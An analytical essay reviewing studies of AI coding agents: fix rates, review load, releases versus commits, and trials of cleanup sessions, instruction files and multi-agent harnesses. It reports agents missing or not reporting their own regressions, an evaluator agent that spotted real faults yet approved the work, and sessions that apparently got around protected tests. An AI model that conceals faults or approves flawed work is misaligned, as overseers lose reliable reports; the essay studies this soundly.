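Kraishan's count of follow-up commits also mixes repairs with new features. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) separated the two by tracking individual lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. The rate at which later commits changed or removed lines was not clearly different for agent-written and human-written code (11 percent higher for agents, interval −15 to +45). But corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, affected agent-written lines at a 49 percent higher rate.

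## Why checking and correcting take more work

If agent-written lines need more corrections, as Xia and Miller found, developers have to trace and fix the additional faults. They should also review each change before accepting it. An agent can save hours of typing and still create more work for a team if reviewing and fixing its changes takes longer than writing them would have.

### Fixes that need fixes

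Suppose that each merged change needs f later fixes on average, and that the fixes need fixing at the same rate. One request then leads to one change, f fixes, f² fixes to those fixes, and so on:

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

With f = 0.229, a request takes 1.30 changes in total. With f = 0.5 it takes 2, and with f = 0.9 it takes 10. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured whether fixes need fixing as often as other changes do.

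The formula also counts the number of changes, not the hours they take. If finding and correcting a fault takes three times as long as the original change did, f = 0.229 raises the total effort by 89 percent instead of 30. Faults that appear far from their cause can easily take that long to fix. For example, when a customer of the online shop complains about an invoice, the programmer will start with `invoice.py`, which nobody has touched for months, but the change that caused the mismatch is in `checkout.py`.

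The value 0.229 comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which tracked merged pull requests by five agents in popular GitHub repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. It counted a later pull request as a candidate fix if it was a bug-fix pull request, merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring changelogs and generated files. Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix.

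A later fix to the same file may be unrelated to the earlier change, since a busy file may get several fixes in a month. So human annotators and a language model also judged whether the later pull request corrected the specific change made in the earlier one. Only 4.5 percent of the agent pull requests had a verified fix of this kind. The agent pull requests had 263 verified fixes altogether, so f is about 0.06 and the total is about 1.06 changes per request.

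The table compares agents and people over the same months. The odds ratios, shown with 95 percent intervals in brackets, use only repositories that had merged pull requests from both.

| Later fix within 30 days | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 20.9% | 14.7% | 1.41 [1.19 to 1.68] |
| Verified | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.62 [1.10 to 2.39] |

Agents' changes need fixing more often than people's, but most changes by either group need no visible fix in the first month. The verified rates are probably too low, because they leave out slower fixes, fixes inside pull requests of another type, and fixes made only in files that the faulty pull request never touched. The repair for the shop's invoices would not count as a candidate for this last reason, because it would change `invoice.py`. The same rule applied to human pull requests, but if agents overlook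 distant copies more often than people do, the true odds ratio is higher than 1.62.

### Who writes the fixes

The agent that made the original change opened 69.6 percent of the verified fixes, people opened 27.4 percent, and other agents opened 3 percent. People fixed 38 percent of Codex's faults but 5 percent of GitHub Copilot's. Excluding Codex, which doesn't sign its commits, 76 percent of the fixes that agents opened contained no human commits.

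Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only direct corrections made in the first month, while the earlier finding that human developers made most of the later modifications to Devin's code covers modifications of every kind, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Half of the corrections came within a week, when the person who gave the agent its task was probably still working on the same feature.

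Their figures also don't show who noticed the fault, worked out what to ask for and checked the result. An agent seldom returns to a finished task unprompted, so a person probably did much of that work even when the agent wrote every line of the fix.

The number of commits in an agent's pull request gives some warning, before the merge, that it may need a fix later. Among agent pull requests in the same repository that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. Task difficulty could explain this, since hard tasks would need many attempts both before and after merging. Time spent in review made no clear difference.

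### More changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by the same group as the Cursor study, uses internal records from a software company that was pushing its developers to use AI. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

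The company coped mainly by having people read a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 percent. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, these percentages imply that about nine times as many received no human review. They also imply that two-thirds more received human comments, so reviewers were doing more work even though they covered a smaller share of the pull requests.

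This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

Less reassuringly, He and colleagues estimated that at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026, each was opening 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without records from the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes cleared a backlog of old bugs, which would be good news, or dealt with new bugs in AI-written code, which could mean that f was rising.

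One enthusiastic company may not be typical. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied hundreds of firms, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted coding agents at different times. They measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which are tasks a firm marks as done in a tracker such as Jira once the code is in use.

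Their August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) gives that version's findings on review, quoting a report by Ars Technica. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises a November revision with 655 firms and data up to August 2026.

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
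|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no clear change | +14%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The August version measures review time up to the merge, and the November version measures it up to approval. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in resolved issues, but their central estimate in November was above 12 percent. Newer agents may be completing more work, though the sample of firms also changed. Even in the November figures, firms opened about 19 percent more pull requests per resolved issue.

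The revision also estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent while labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. If the second figure covers all review hours, the hours per pull request rose by only about 6 percent. Reviewers would then be busier mainly because more changes were arriving, and much of the 56 percent delay would come from pull requests waiting for a free reviewer.

Adding reviewers is hard because they need to know the code. According to Woodruff, people who were already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews in these firms. Programmers have traditionally gained that familiarity by writing the code, so a team that hands most of the writing to agents may gradually run short of qualified reviewers. Naur would have expected this shortage, but none of these studies followed firms long enough to show it.

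*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Nearly half said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those same agents had written. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from the impression that human reviewers can't keep up.

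Automated review still does only a small share of code review in most firms. About 80 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August version used it by March 2026, but it produced only 23 percent of review comments and covered 11 percent of pull requests.

### Worse code or stricter reviewers

Chen and Stratton also found that the share of pull requests sent back for changes nearly doubled after firms adopted agents. The obvious explanation is that agents submit worse code. The size of pull requests did not clearly change, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, so larger pull requests are a less likely explanation.

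Reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages, and that the firm now required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. A rule like this slows down every AI-written change, and would lead to more requests for revision even if the average quality of the code had stayed the same.

The company study found, by contrast, that after the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also drew about 9 percent more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so reviewers there seem to have spent longer on agents' code without finding more to send back.

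Chen and Stratton's evidence on quality is fairly favourable to agents. Jellyfish, describing a preliminary version, wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. In the November revision, bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimate was slightly negative. With 36 percent more pull requests, this would mean fewer reported bugs per pull request.

But bug reports don't measure how serious a fault was, and the study had no data on outages. Bug reports also don't reveal duplicated rules whose copies still match, or code that is merely hard to extend. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

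Woodruff attributes the steady bug count to reviewers catching the additional faults. If so, software quality has held up only because people are doing more checking, and it could fall if firms cut back on review to speed up delivery. The company study is some evidence against this, because people there reviewed a much smaller share of changes and reversals still didn't become more common. But the company's automated reviewers may have caught the faults instead, or the faults may take longer to appear.

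In public projects, reviewers often don't look at agents' changes. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study that found no recorded human review for 61.4 percent of agent pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects that merge some changes without review skipped it for 69 percent of agents' pull requests that changed tests, 41 percent of their refactorings and 25 percent of their bug fixes. The rates for human pull requests ranged from 8 to 14 percent. The share of agents' changes that nobody reviewed fell over the period. Refactorings are among the changes that most need a human reader, because tests can't judge the design.

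*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) examined 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider changes in how people develop software. Without this comparison group, the study would have suggested that agents make developers careless.

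A project's adoption of visible agents doesn't seem to explain why its reviews became thinner. AI could still be part of the cause, because the comparison group may have used AI tools that left no trace. Developers who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8 percent longer. Longer descriptions could make a change easier to review or just add more text to read.

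### Many more commits and a few more releases

If reviewing and repairing take up much of the time agents save, finished software should grow much more slowly than code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

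Adopting everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent. Each release therefore took, on average, about 2.2 times as many commits as before.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who have to review it and release it. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code (A) and human effort (H), the formula is

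output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Set A, H and output to 1 before adoption. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by just 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, and the full model links several such stages, but the single stage is enough to show how a large rise in commits could produce a small rise in releases. Nothing in the calculation requires agents to write bad code.

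Chen and Stratton's model has a similar ceiling, though it allows code quality to change. In their simulations, if reviewing keeps improving at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent.

We can also estimate roughly how much of the gap additional fixes could explain. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases, or about 1.9 times as many pull requests per release. Using the candidate rates from *Who Finishes the Job?* as f, an agent's change would lead to 1.26 changes in total and a human's to 1.17. That is a difference of 8 percent, while the gap is over 90 percent. Fixes could explain the whole gap only if each agent pull request needed about 0.56 fixes on average, which is more than twice the candidate rate, and most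 of those candidates are false alarms.

This comparison combines two samples and leaves out late fixes and work that teams abandoned before merging. Poor code could also slow releases by taking up reviewers' time, as Chen and Stratton think it does. But unless these studies have missed most of the fixes, repairs after merging explain only a small part of the gap.

The gap was similar with older tools. Autocomplete raised the number of lines by 228 percent, commits by 36 percent and releases by only 10 percent, even though a person chose which suggestions to accept. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a project that publishes a new version every month makes twelve releases a year however much its developers put into each one.

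Limited demand may be another reason. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and found that the number of new applications has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some and barely in others. Total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them fail to find even a modest audience. The additional applications may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The researchers say they can't tell which from their data, and they have no direct measure of quality.

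In a widely cited trial that the evaluation group METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools. Those tools are now obsolete, and the company study found large gains with later ones, but the gains depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12 percent, which could be due to chance. He et al. consider this consistent with METR's slowdown, which also involved mature projects.

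The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. If age is the cause, today's gains could shrink as these repositories get older, even if agents add no more faults than people do.

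## Trials of remedies: prompts, clean-up sessions, tests and notes

If agents' changes make a codebase harder to work on, its owners can ask the agents for cleaner code, schedule time for cleanup, protect the tests or leave notes for the next session. Trials of these remedies also provide evidence about causes. For example, if removing every overly complex function doesn't make the next change easier, complexity probably wasn't the cause of the difficulty.

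### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues compared SlopCodeBench's basic prompt with two longer ones on three GPT models. The "anti-slop" prompt tells the agent to avoid faults such as huge functions, heavy nesting, unnecessary error checks and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells it to plan before coding, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor it. This prompt also lists most of the same faults, so the trial doesn't show what planning does by itself.

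| Model | Prompt | Strict score | Core score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
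| GPT 5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human repositories' average of 0.34. So the model could write much tidier code than it did by default, which fits the argument that agents write untidy code because people ask them only to pass the tests. But the design may have improved less than the scores, because the prompt names several of the things the scores count.

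The tidier code wasn't more correct. GPT 5.5 passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the basic prompt, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. If the checkpoints were independent, a gap as large as the one between 29 and 18 would occur by chance about one time in twelve. But plan-first lowered the strict scores of all three models while slightly raising their core scores, so the agents still built the main features and probably missed more of the details. One possible reason is that both prompts discourage "extra defensive checks", while some of the hidden tests check how a program handles errors. The published scores for these prompts don't separate out those tests, so this is a guess.

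The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1 percent on average, and in most cases they did not stop the decline. The code started out better, then got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which produced better code at the end than at the start.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may partly explain why quality fell. From the second checkpoint on, it includes the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes", which discourages the restructuring that would limit erosion. But quality also fell with the plan-first prompt, which includes a request for refactoring at every checkpoint. Asking for clean code seems to affect how an agent writes new code more than how it treats existing code.

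### Forty-seven finished issues and no sign-in

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin tested scheduled cleanup after one of Servera Bondroit's projects went wrong. The project, a training exercise at Microsoft, was an application to help housing staff coordinate energy-saving work on residents' homes. Servera Bondroit spent weeks refining the requirements with agents and had an early version with working sign-in. A coordinating agent then divided a backlog of more than 180 issues among agents working in parallel, and they completed 47 in five days. Their checks passed, but Servera Bondroit couldn't sign in to the new version.

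The agents had moved the project to a new layout, replacing the working version. The new version passed a check for blocking users who hadn't signed in, but it lacked other things that sign-in needed, including the records linking user accounts to staff members. A log from the earlier version shows that, without such a record, the application could accept a user's account and role and still deny them access.

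So somebody had already learned about this requirement, but the agents that built the replacement apparently didn't know about it. This resembles the loss of design knowledge that Naur described. However, the history doesn't show what those agents had read, and Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin list four other possible explanations, including that nobody could use the replacement and report what was wrong with it. Cleaning up the code wouldn't have restored the missing records. Their experiment therefore tests a narrower question: whether code gets worse as agents add features, and whether regular cleanup helps.

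### A cleanup session after every feature

The agents in the experiment built a small Python package for managing cases. They added ten features in a fixed order and then received a change request they hadn't seen before. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT 6.1 Sol) each built the package 21 times under each of five schedules, for 315 runs in total.

In a consolidation session, the agent looks for duplication, complex functions, unclear names and dead code, and keeps a refactoring only if the tests still pass. It can add tests, and it leaves a design note of up to 300 words. In a review session, the agent can't edit the code but leaves a review note with the same word limit. In a repair session, the agent fixes anything that violates the specifications it has received so far. One schedule instead allows longer feature sessions, to test whether any benefit of consolidation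 comes from the extra time.

The table shows the average share of the 127 hidden feature tests that passed after ten features, and how many of the 21 runs per model completed the change request.

| Schedule for each feature | Minutes allowed | Feature tests passed | Sonnet | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature only | 30 | 96.74% | 21 | 6 | 19 |
| Longer feature session | 45 | 96.96% | 20 | 7 | 19 |
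| Feature, then consolidation | 30 + 15 | 98.15% | 21 | 8 | 17 |
| Feature, then review | 30 + 15 | 97.49% | 21 | 16 | 17 |
| Feature, then repair | 30 + 15 | 98.19% | 20 | 11 | 20 |

The outcome of one GPT run is unknown in both the consolidation and the review schedule.

Consolidation did clean up the code. None of the 63 consolidated packages contained a function with a complexity above 10, whereas 3.4 percent of the functions in GPT's feature-only packages exceeded that level. But compared with longer sessions, consolidation raised the share of tests passed by only 1.19 points (interval 0.10 to 2.22). Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin had decided in advance that a gain of less than ten points wouldn't be worthwhile. The task was too easy to allow a gain that large, because the share was already 96.96 percent with longer sessions, which left room for only 3.04 points more.

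Repair sessions raised the scores as much as consolidation did, but left the complex functions in place. GPT's packages accounted for most of the gain, and they averaged 95.28 percent under both schedules, even though 3.3 percent of their functions were still too complex after repair. Consolidation therefore probably helped because the work got a second look, with little or no contribution from tidier structure.

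Consolidation also roughly doubled spending on the ten features, to between 1.84 and 2.25 times that of feature-only runs. For GPT, it added about 131 credits per run, and the later change request cost about 1 credit less. At that rate, consolidation would pay for itself after about 150 change requests. For the other two models, the change request cost slightly more after consolidation. These figures are rough because they leave out runs with unresolved bills, and the small differences in change-request cost could easily be due to chance. The feature-only code was also fairly tidy, so consolidation might pay off sooner in a messier codebase.

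The longer sessions were a poor control for spending, because agents in them had twice the credit allowance of the feature-only agents but used about the same amount. These agents presumably stopped when they thought they had finished, so giving an agent more time has little effect if it doesn't know that anything is wrong.

### Review, cleanup and the change request

The change request called for dividing the cases into regions and letting managers approve transfers between regions. A run succeeded only if it passed all 15 new tests and every feature test that had passed before. Sonnet and GPT usually succeeded under every schedule, but Gemini succeeded in only 8 of 21 runs with consolidation, compared with 16 of 21 with review.

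Gemini's usual mistake concerned the restricted view of the data that the package gives to contractors, which must refuse every attempt to change anything. An agent can write that rule in two ways, which look roughly like this:

```python
BLOCKED = {"open_case", "assign_case"}   # allow everything else
ALLOWED = {"list_cases", "read_case"}    # refuse everything else
```

Both versions work until someone adds a method. Gemini's views blocked the methods it had identified as able to change data. When the change request introduced new ones, such as `approve_handoff`, the views let contractors use them. The first version looks reasonable on its own and is neither complex nor repetitive, so a cleanup session has no obvious reason to change it. Gemini's feature-only packages had no duplicated lines and almost no complex functions, so consolidation had little to clean up, and the fault remained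 in most runs.

If the advantage of review is real, looking for faults may help more than working towards numerical targets for tidiness. But the evidence is limited. Taken alone, a gap as large as 16 against 8 would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin put that figure at 22 percent after adjusting for the eight comparisons of this kind. The gap between review and feature-only work is wider, at 16 against 6, and alone would arise by chance about 0.5 percent of the time, but anyone who picks that pair does so after seeing the results. Nobody checked whether the review notes mentioned the fault, and review didn't help the other two models.

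### Rollback and protected tests

Even without cleanup, none of the 126 feature-only and longer-session runs ended with a regression. The agents may still have broken things along the way, but the controlling software rolled back every failed attempt at a feature, which would have hidden the damage. It also kept agents from editing accepted tests, apart from a narrow exception in repair sessions.

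These protections should keep most faults that visible tests can detect from reaching the next session. If inherited test failures cause most of the harm, as they seemed to in SWE-Maintain, rollback is a more direct remedy than cleanup. But there were no unprotected runs for comparison, so the newer models and the easy task could also explain why so little broke.

The protections also made it harder to add features. In many GPT runs, an early test required the contractors' view to refuse any method outside a fixed list, as in the second version above. The ninth feature, priority ranking, needed a new method in that view. Adding it made the old test fail, and the agent wasn't allowed to change the test. Some sessions ended with the agent asking for permission, but nobody was there to reply. Only 5 of the 21 feature-only GPT runs delivered every feature. With consolidation or repair, 12 did,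 though it isn't clear how those sessions got around the test. Protecting a test can preserve a rule that is too strict, just as the written record of a story can preserve a character's wrong name.

GPT and Gemini made opposite choices about the same requirement. Neither choice looked wrong at the time, but each caused trouble with a different later request. We would expect this if poor foresight is one cause of decay. Neither tidier code nor more passing tests would have revealed the problem in advance.

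These results all come from one small package that cost about two dollars to build. Ten features are too few to distinguish slow decay from none, and an agent could read the whole package, which it can't do with a large repository. The researchers also changed the experiment's design after registering it and ran 16 versions of its software, so the smaller differences they found are less reliable than the near-absence of regressions.

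### Refactoring the same code repeatedly

Regular cleanup only helps if agents can restructure code without damaging it. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files for readability five times in a row, using a fresh request each time. The files came from a public collection of standard algorithms and already followed good practice.

The model made most of its changes early. It left 45 percent of the lines unchanged in the first round, 76 percent in the second and 92 percent in the fifth. By the end, the average file had grown from about three functions to six, and from 58 lines of code to 73. The researchers also made versions of the files with meaningless names or no comments, and after five rounds these had nearly the same structure as the originals. Repeated refactoring therefore seems to settle down, which is encouraging for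 scheduled clean-up. However, a prompt that emphasised names led the model to keep renaming things, which affected about 20 percent of lines even in later rounds.

Orlanski and colleagues cite the study by Peitek and colleagues as evidence that code degrades when models repeatedly modify it. However, Peitek and colleagues measured how much the code changed, but not whether it became better or worse.

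Without being asked, the model also removed many of the comments, including nearly all of those inside the code. This could do harm in a real project, because comments sometimes record why a programmer did something in an unusual way. Deleting them makes the code look tidier but leaves the next session with even less of the design knowledge that agents already lack.

The refactoring sometimes broke the code, which Peitek and colleagues describe as rare but possible in every round. They did not count test failures they considered superficial, such as a reworded error message or a function that returned a more general type of list. That is reasonable for a self-contained algorithm, but in a larger program other code may depend on exactly these details, and changes to error handling were one of the few things that predicted trouble in CodeThread. The risk in a real codebase is therefore probably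 higher than these tests suggest.

The files also had no connections to the rest of a program, so the model never had to find and merge copies of the same rule, as it would in the online shop. Peitek and colleagues mention a recent benchmark of refactoring across whole repositories in which models had a low success rate. If current agents still do poorly at this, cleanup sessions may be worst at removing the kind of duplication that causes inconsistency.

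### Instruction files

If agents degrade code because they don't know its design, writing the design down should help. Many projects do this in an instruction file, which usually describes the repository, the commands for running and testing it, and the conventions to follow.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four models on 300 tasks from popular Python repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones. The success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' own files, which were available only for the lesser-known repositories. Chance could explain both that gain and the small losses with model-written files.

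The agents did follow the instructions. They used a Python tool called `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more code, which is why they cost more. But descriptions of the repository didn't help them reach a relevant file in fewer steps, so they could evidently find a first one without help. The missed edits described earlier involve the last relevant file, which this measure doesn't cover.

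*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness, but its test was smaller, covering three Python repositories, and could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. One way of supplying the context files did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

These results count against the idea that agents fail single tasks because they lack a description of the repository. They are much weaker evidence about decay, because each task was a single change scored by whether the tests passed. A file that led agents to a better design would have earned no credit. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend files for conventions that an agent couldn't work out from the code. Structured records helped more with long stories, perhaps because the models writing the stories rarely went back to earlier chapters, whereas a coding agent constantly rereads the code.

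### Handovers and a separate checker

Anthropic has tried to solve the problem of lost knowledge with a specialised harness, the first version of which it presented in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. According to VentureBeat, one agent sets up the project, and each later session makes a small amount of progress and leaves files for the next. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin write that the files include a progress note, a list of features and a script that starts the application. Before adding anything to a chat application, for instance, a new session starts it, sends a message and checks that a reply arrives. A similar check that signed in and opened a case would have exposed the problem in Servera Bondroit's project.

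Applications built this way often looked impressive but had bugs that showed up in use. Anthropic therefore added two more agents. A planner expands the user's request into a specification, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. The builder and the evaluator agree on what each feature must do before the builder starts on it. For the level editor of the retro game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria.

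The game built with the full harness was playable, unlike the single agent's version. But each system was run only once, and the comparison is uneven. The harness cost more than 20 times as much, and its planner had expanded the one-sentence request into a 16-feature specification, so the two systems weren't building the same game.

In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements were acceptable. But making a separate evaluator more sceptical was still much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. This fits the finding that agents usually miss their first mistake unless something visibly fails, because a separate evaluator gives the builder a visible failure to respond to.

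Some parts of the harness became unnecessary as the models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it judged that it was running out of context, so the first harness regularly cleared the conversation and started a fresh session. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed its work divided into separate features and ran coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also warns that a harness contains assumptions about a model's weaknesses that can become outdated.

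The evaluator was still useful with the newer model, at least on hard tasks. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the agents built a music production program. The evaluator reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

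## What an evaluation must measure to reveal slow decay

A benchmark that scores one change at a time can't detect slow decay, because each change may look fine on its own. Scoring a long series of changes can reveal falling success, but harder tasks or bad luck may be the cause. Detecting decay and ruling out these other causes takes a more elaborate design, which none of the benchmarks described so far fully implements.

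### Letting damage build up

To reveal slow decay, an evaluation must make the agent keep working on code it wrote earlier. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports, starts every task from the developers' code, so an agent that pasted a shop's discount rule into five files would never have to find those copies in a later task.

Researchers also have to run the hidden tests from earlier requests after each new one. Otherwise they miss anything the agent breaks in older features, and the agent probably won't report it. In *FeatureArc* (2026), ten coding agents extended software features over 2 to 10 stages. After a failure, the agents did not notice the error in about 95 percent of the following stages, and their own tests rarely covered earlier work.

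A simple pass rate over all these tests still mixes broken behaviour with behaviour the agent never built. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin separate the two with a loss rate:

loss rate = required behaviours that once worked and now fail / required behaviours that once worked

Suppose a program has 100 required behaviours, 80 have worked at some point, and 4 of those 80 now fail. The pass rate is 76 percent, but the loss rate is 5 percent, because the other 20 failures are unfinished work. Researchers also have to retire a test when a later request overrides it, or they will count a change the agent was asked to make as damage.

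### Separating decay from difficulty and luck

To tell whether an agent struggles because the codebase is bad or because the task is hard, researchers also have to run the same request on better code, such as the developers' version or a repaired copy of the agent's.

The two sets of runs may also differ for reasons other than the code. For instance, if a provider updates its model between them, the effect of the update could be mistaken for an effect of the code. Pan and colleagues started both sets from identical code at the first step, which reveals such differences.

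Even a good paired comparison doesn't show what is wrong with the agent's code. To find out, researchers could randomly assign the agent's codebases to four groups: one left alone, one with only the broken behaviour fixed, one with only the structure tidied, and one with both done. The group with only its structure tidied would have to keep its broken behaviour. Programmers would normally fix it, but doing so here would mix the two remedies again.

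*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closest to this. It runs the same later request on human code, agent code that has passed verification and agent code that has not passed it, then adds repair. This separates correct code from faulty code, but tidiness needs a separate comparison. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin assigned repair sessions to some of their runs, but there were few regressions to fix.

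### Testing the next change and its cost

A surprise request at the end is a better test of how adaptable the code is than a series of planned features, especially if the agent knows where the series is heading. Researchers can have an agent carry out the same request on a copy of every finished codebase, regardless of how its development went.

A single surprise request is a small sample, because it may happen to suit one design. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin therefore suggest several requests, each on its own branch so that none affects the others. Success also depends on how much the software already does, because a change can't break a feature the software never had. In their experiment, 16 of the 21 feature-only GPT packages lacked priority ranking, and the final request succeeded in 14 of those 16.

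An agent may also succeed on decayed code by using more time, tokens or human effort, so the evaluation has to record all three. Pan and colleagues compared the 325 cases in which the agent passed every test from both starting points. Agents typically used about 3 percent more tokens on their own code, a difference that chance could explain. But this comparison leaves out every case in which the inherited code made the agent fail, so it could miss the damage that requires the most extra work. A spending cap can also hide damage, because an agent that reaches it delivers less instead of spending more.

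### How long the series must be

In the earlier model of damage and repair, an evaluation needs far fewer codebases if it follows each one through more changes. Suppose one change in ten adds an inconsistency, and researchers want to distinguish a repair rate of 2 percent from no repair. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 1,900 codebases of each kind after ten changes, about 230 after twenty, and about 18 after fifty.

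Long series therefore take much less work for this purpose, even counting the extra changes. The calculation assumes that researchers can find every inconsistency, but real tests miss some, so the true numbers would be higher. It also compares only the final counts. Scoring every step would also show when the damage appeared and whether it was levelling off.

### How many pairs are enough

The number of tasks a paired comparison needs depends on how often the two runs in a pair have different outcomes. In SWE-Maintain, when success also required earlier tests to pass, only the run from developer history succeeded in 346 of the 1,996 pairs, and only the run from agent history succeeded in 66. The outcomes therefore differed in 412 pairs, or 20.6 percent.

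Let d be the share of pairs that disagree and g the gap researchers want to detect. With the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, the approximate number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

For d = 0.206 and g = 0.03, this gives

n = 7.84 × 0.2051 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,800

Detecting a gap of 14 points would take about 75 pairs, while detecting a gap of 1 point would take about 16,000. SWE-Maintain was therefore large enough for its main result, but its 619 pairs with clean starting code could reliably detect only gaps of at least four or five points.

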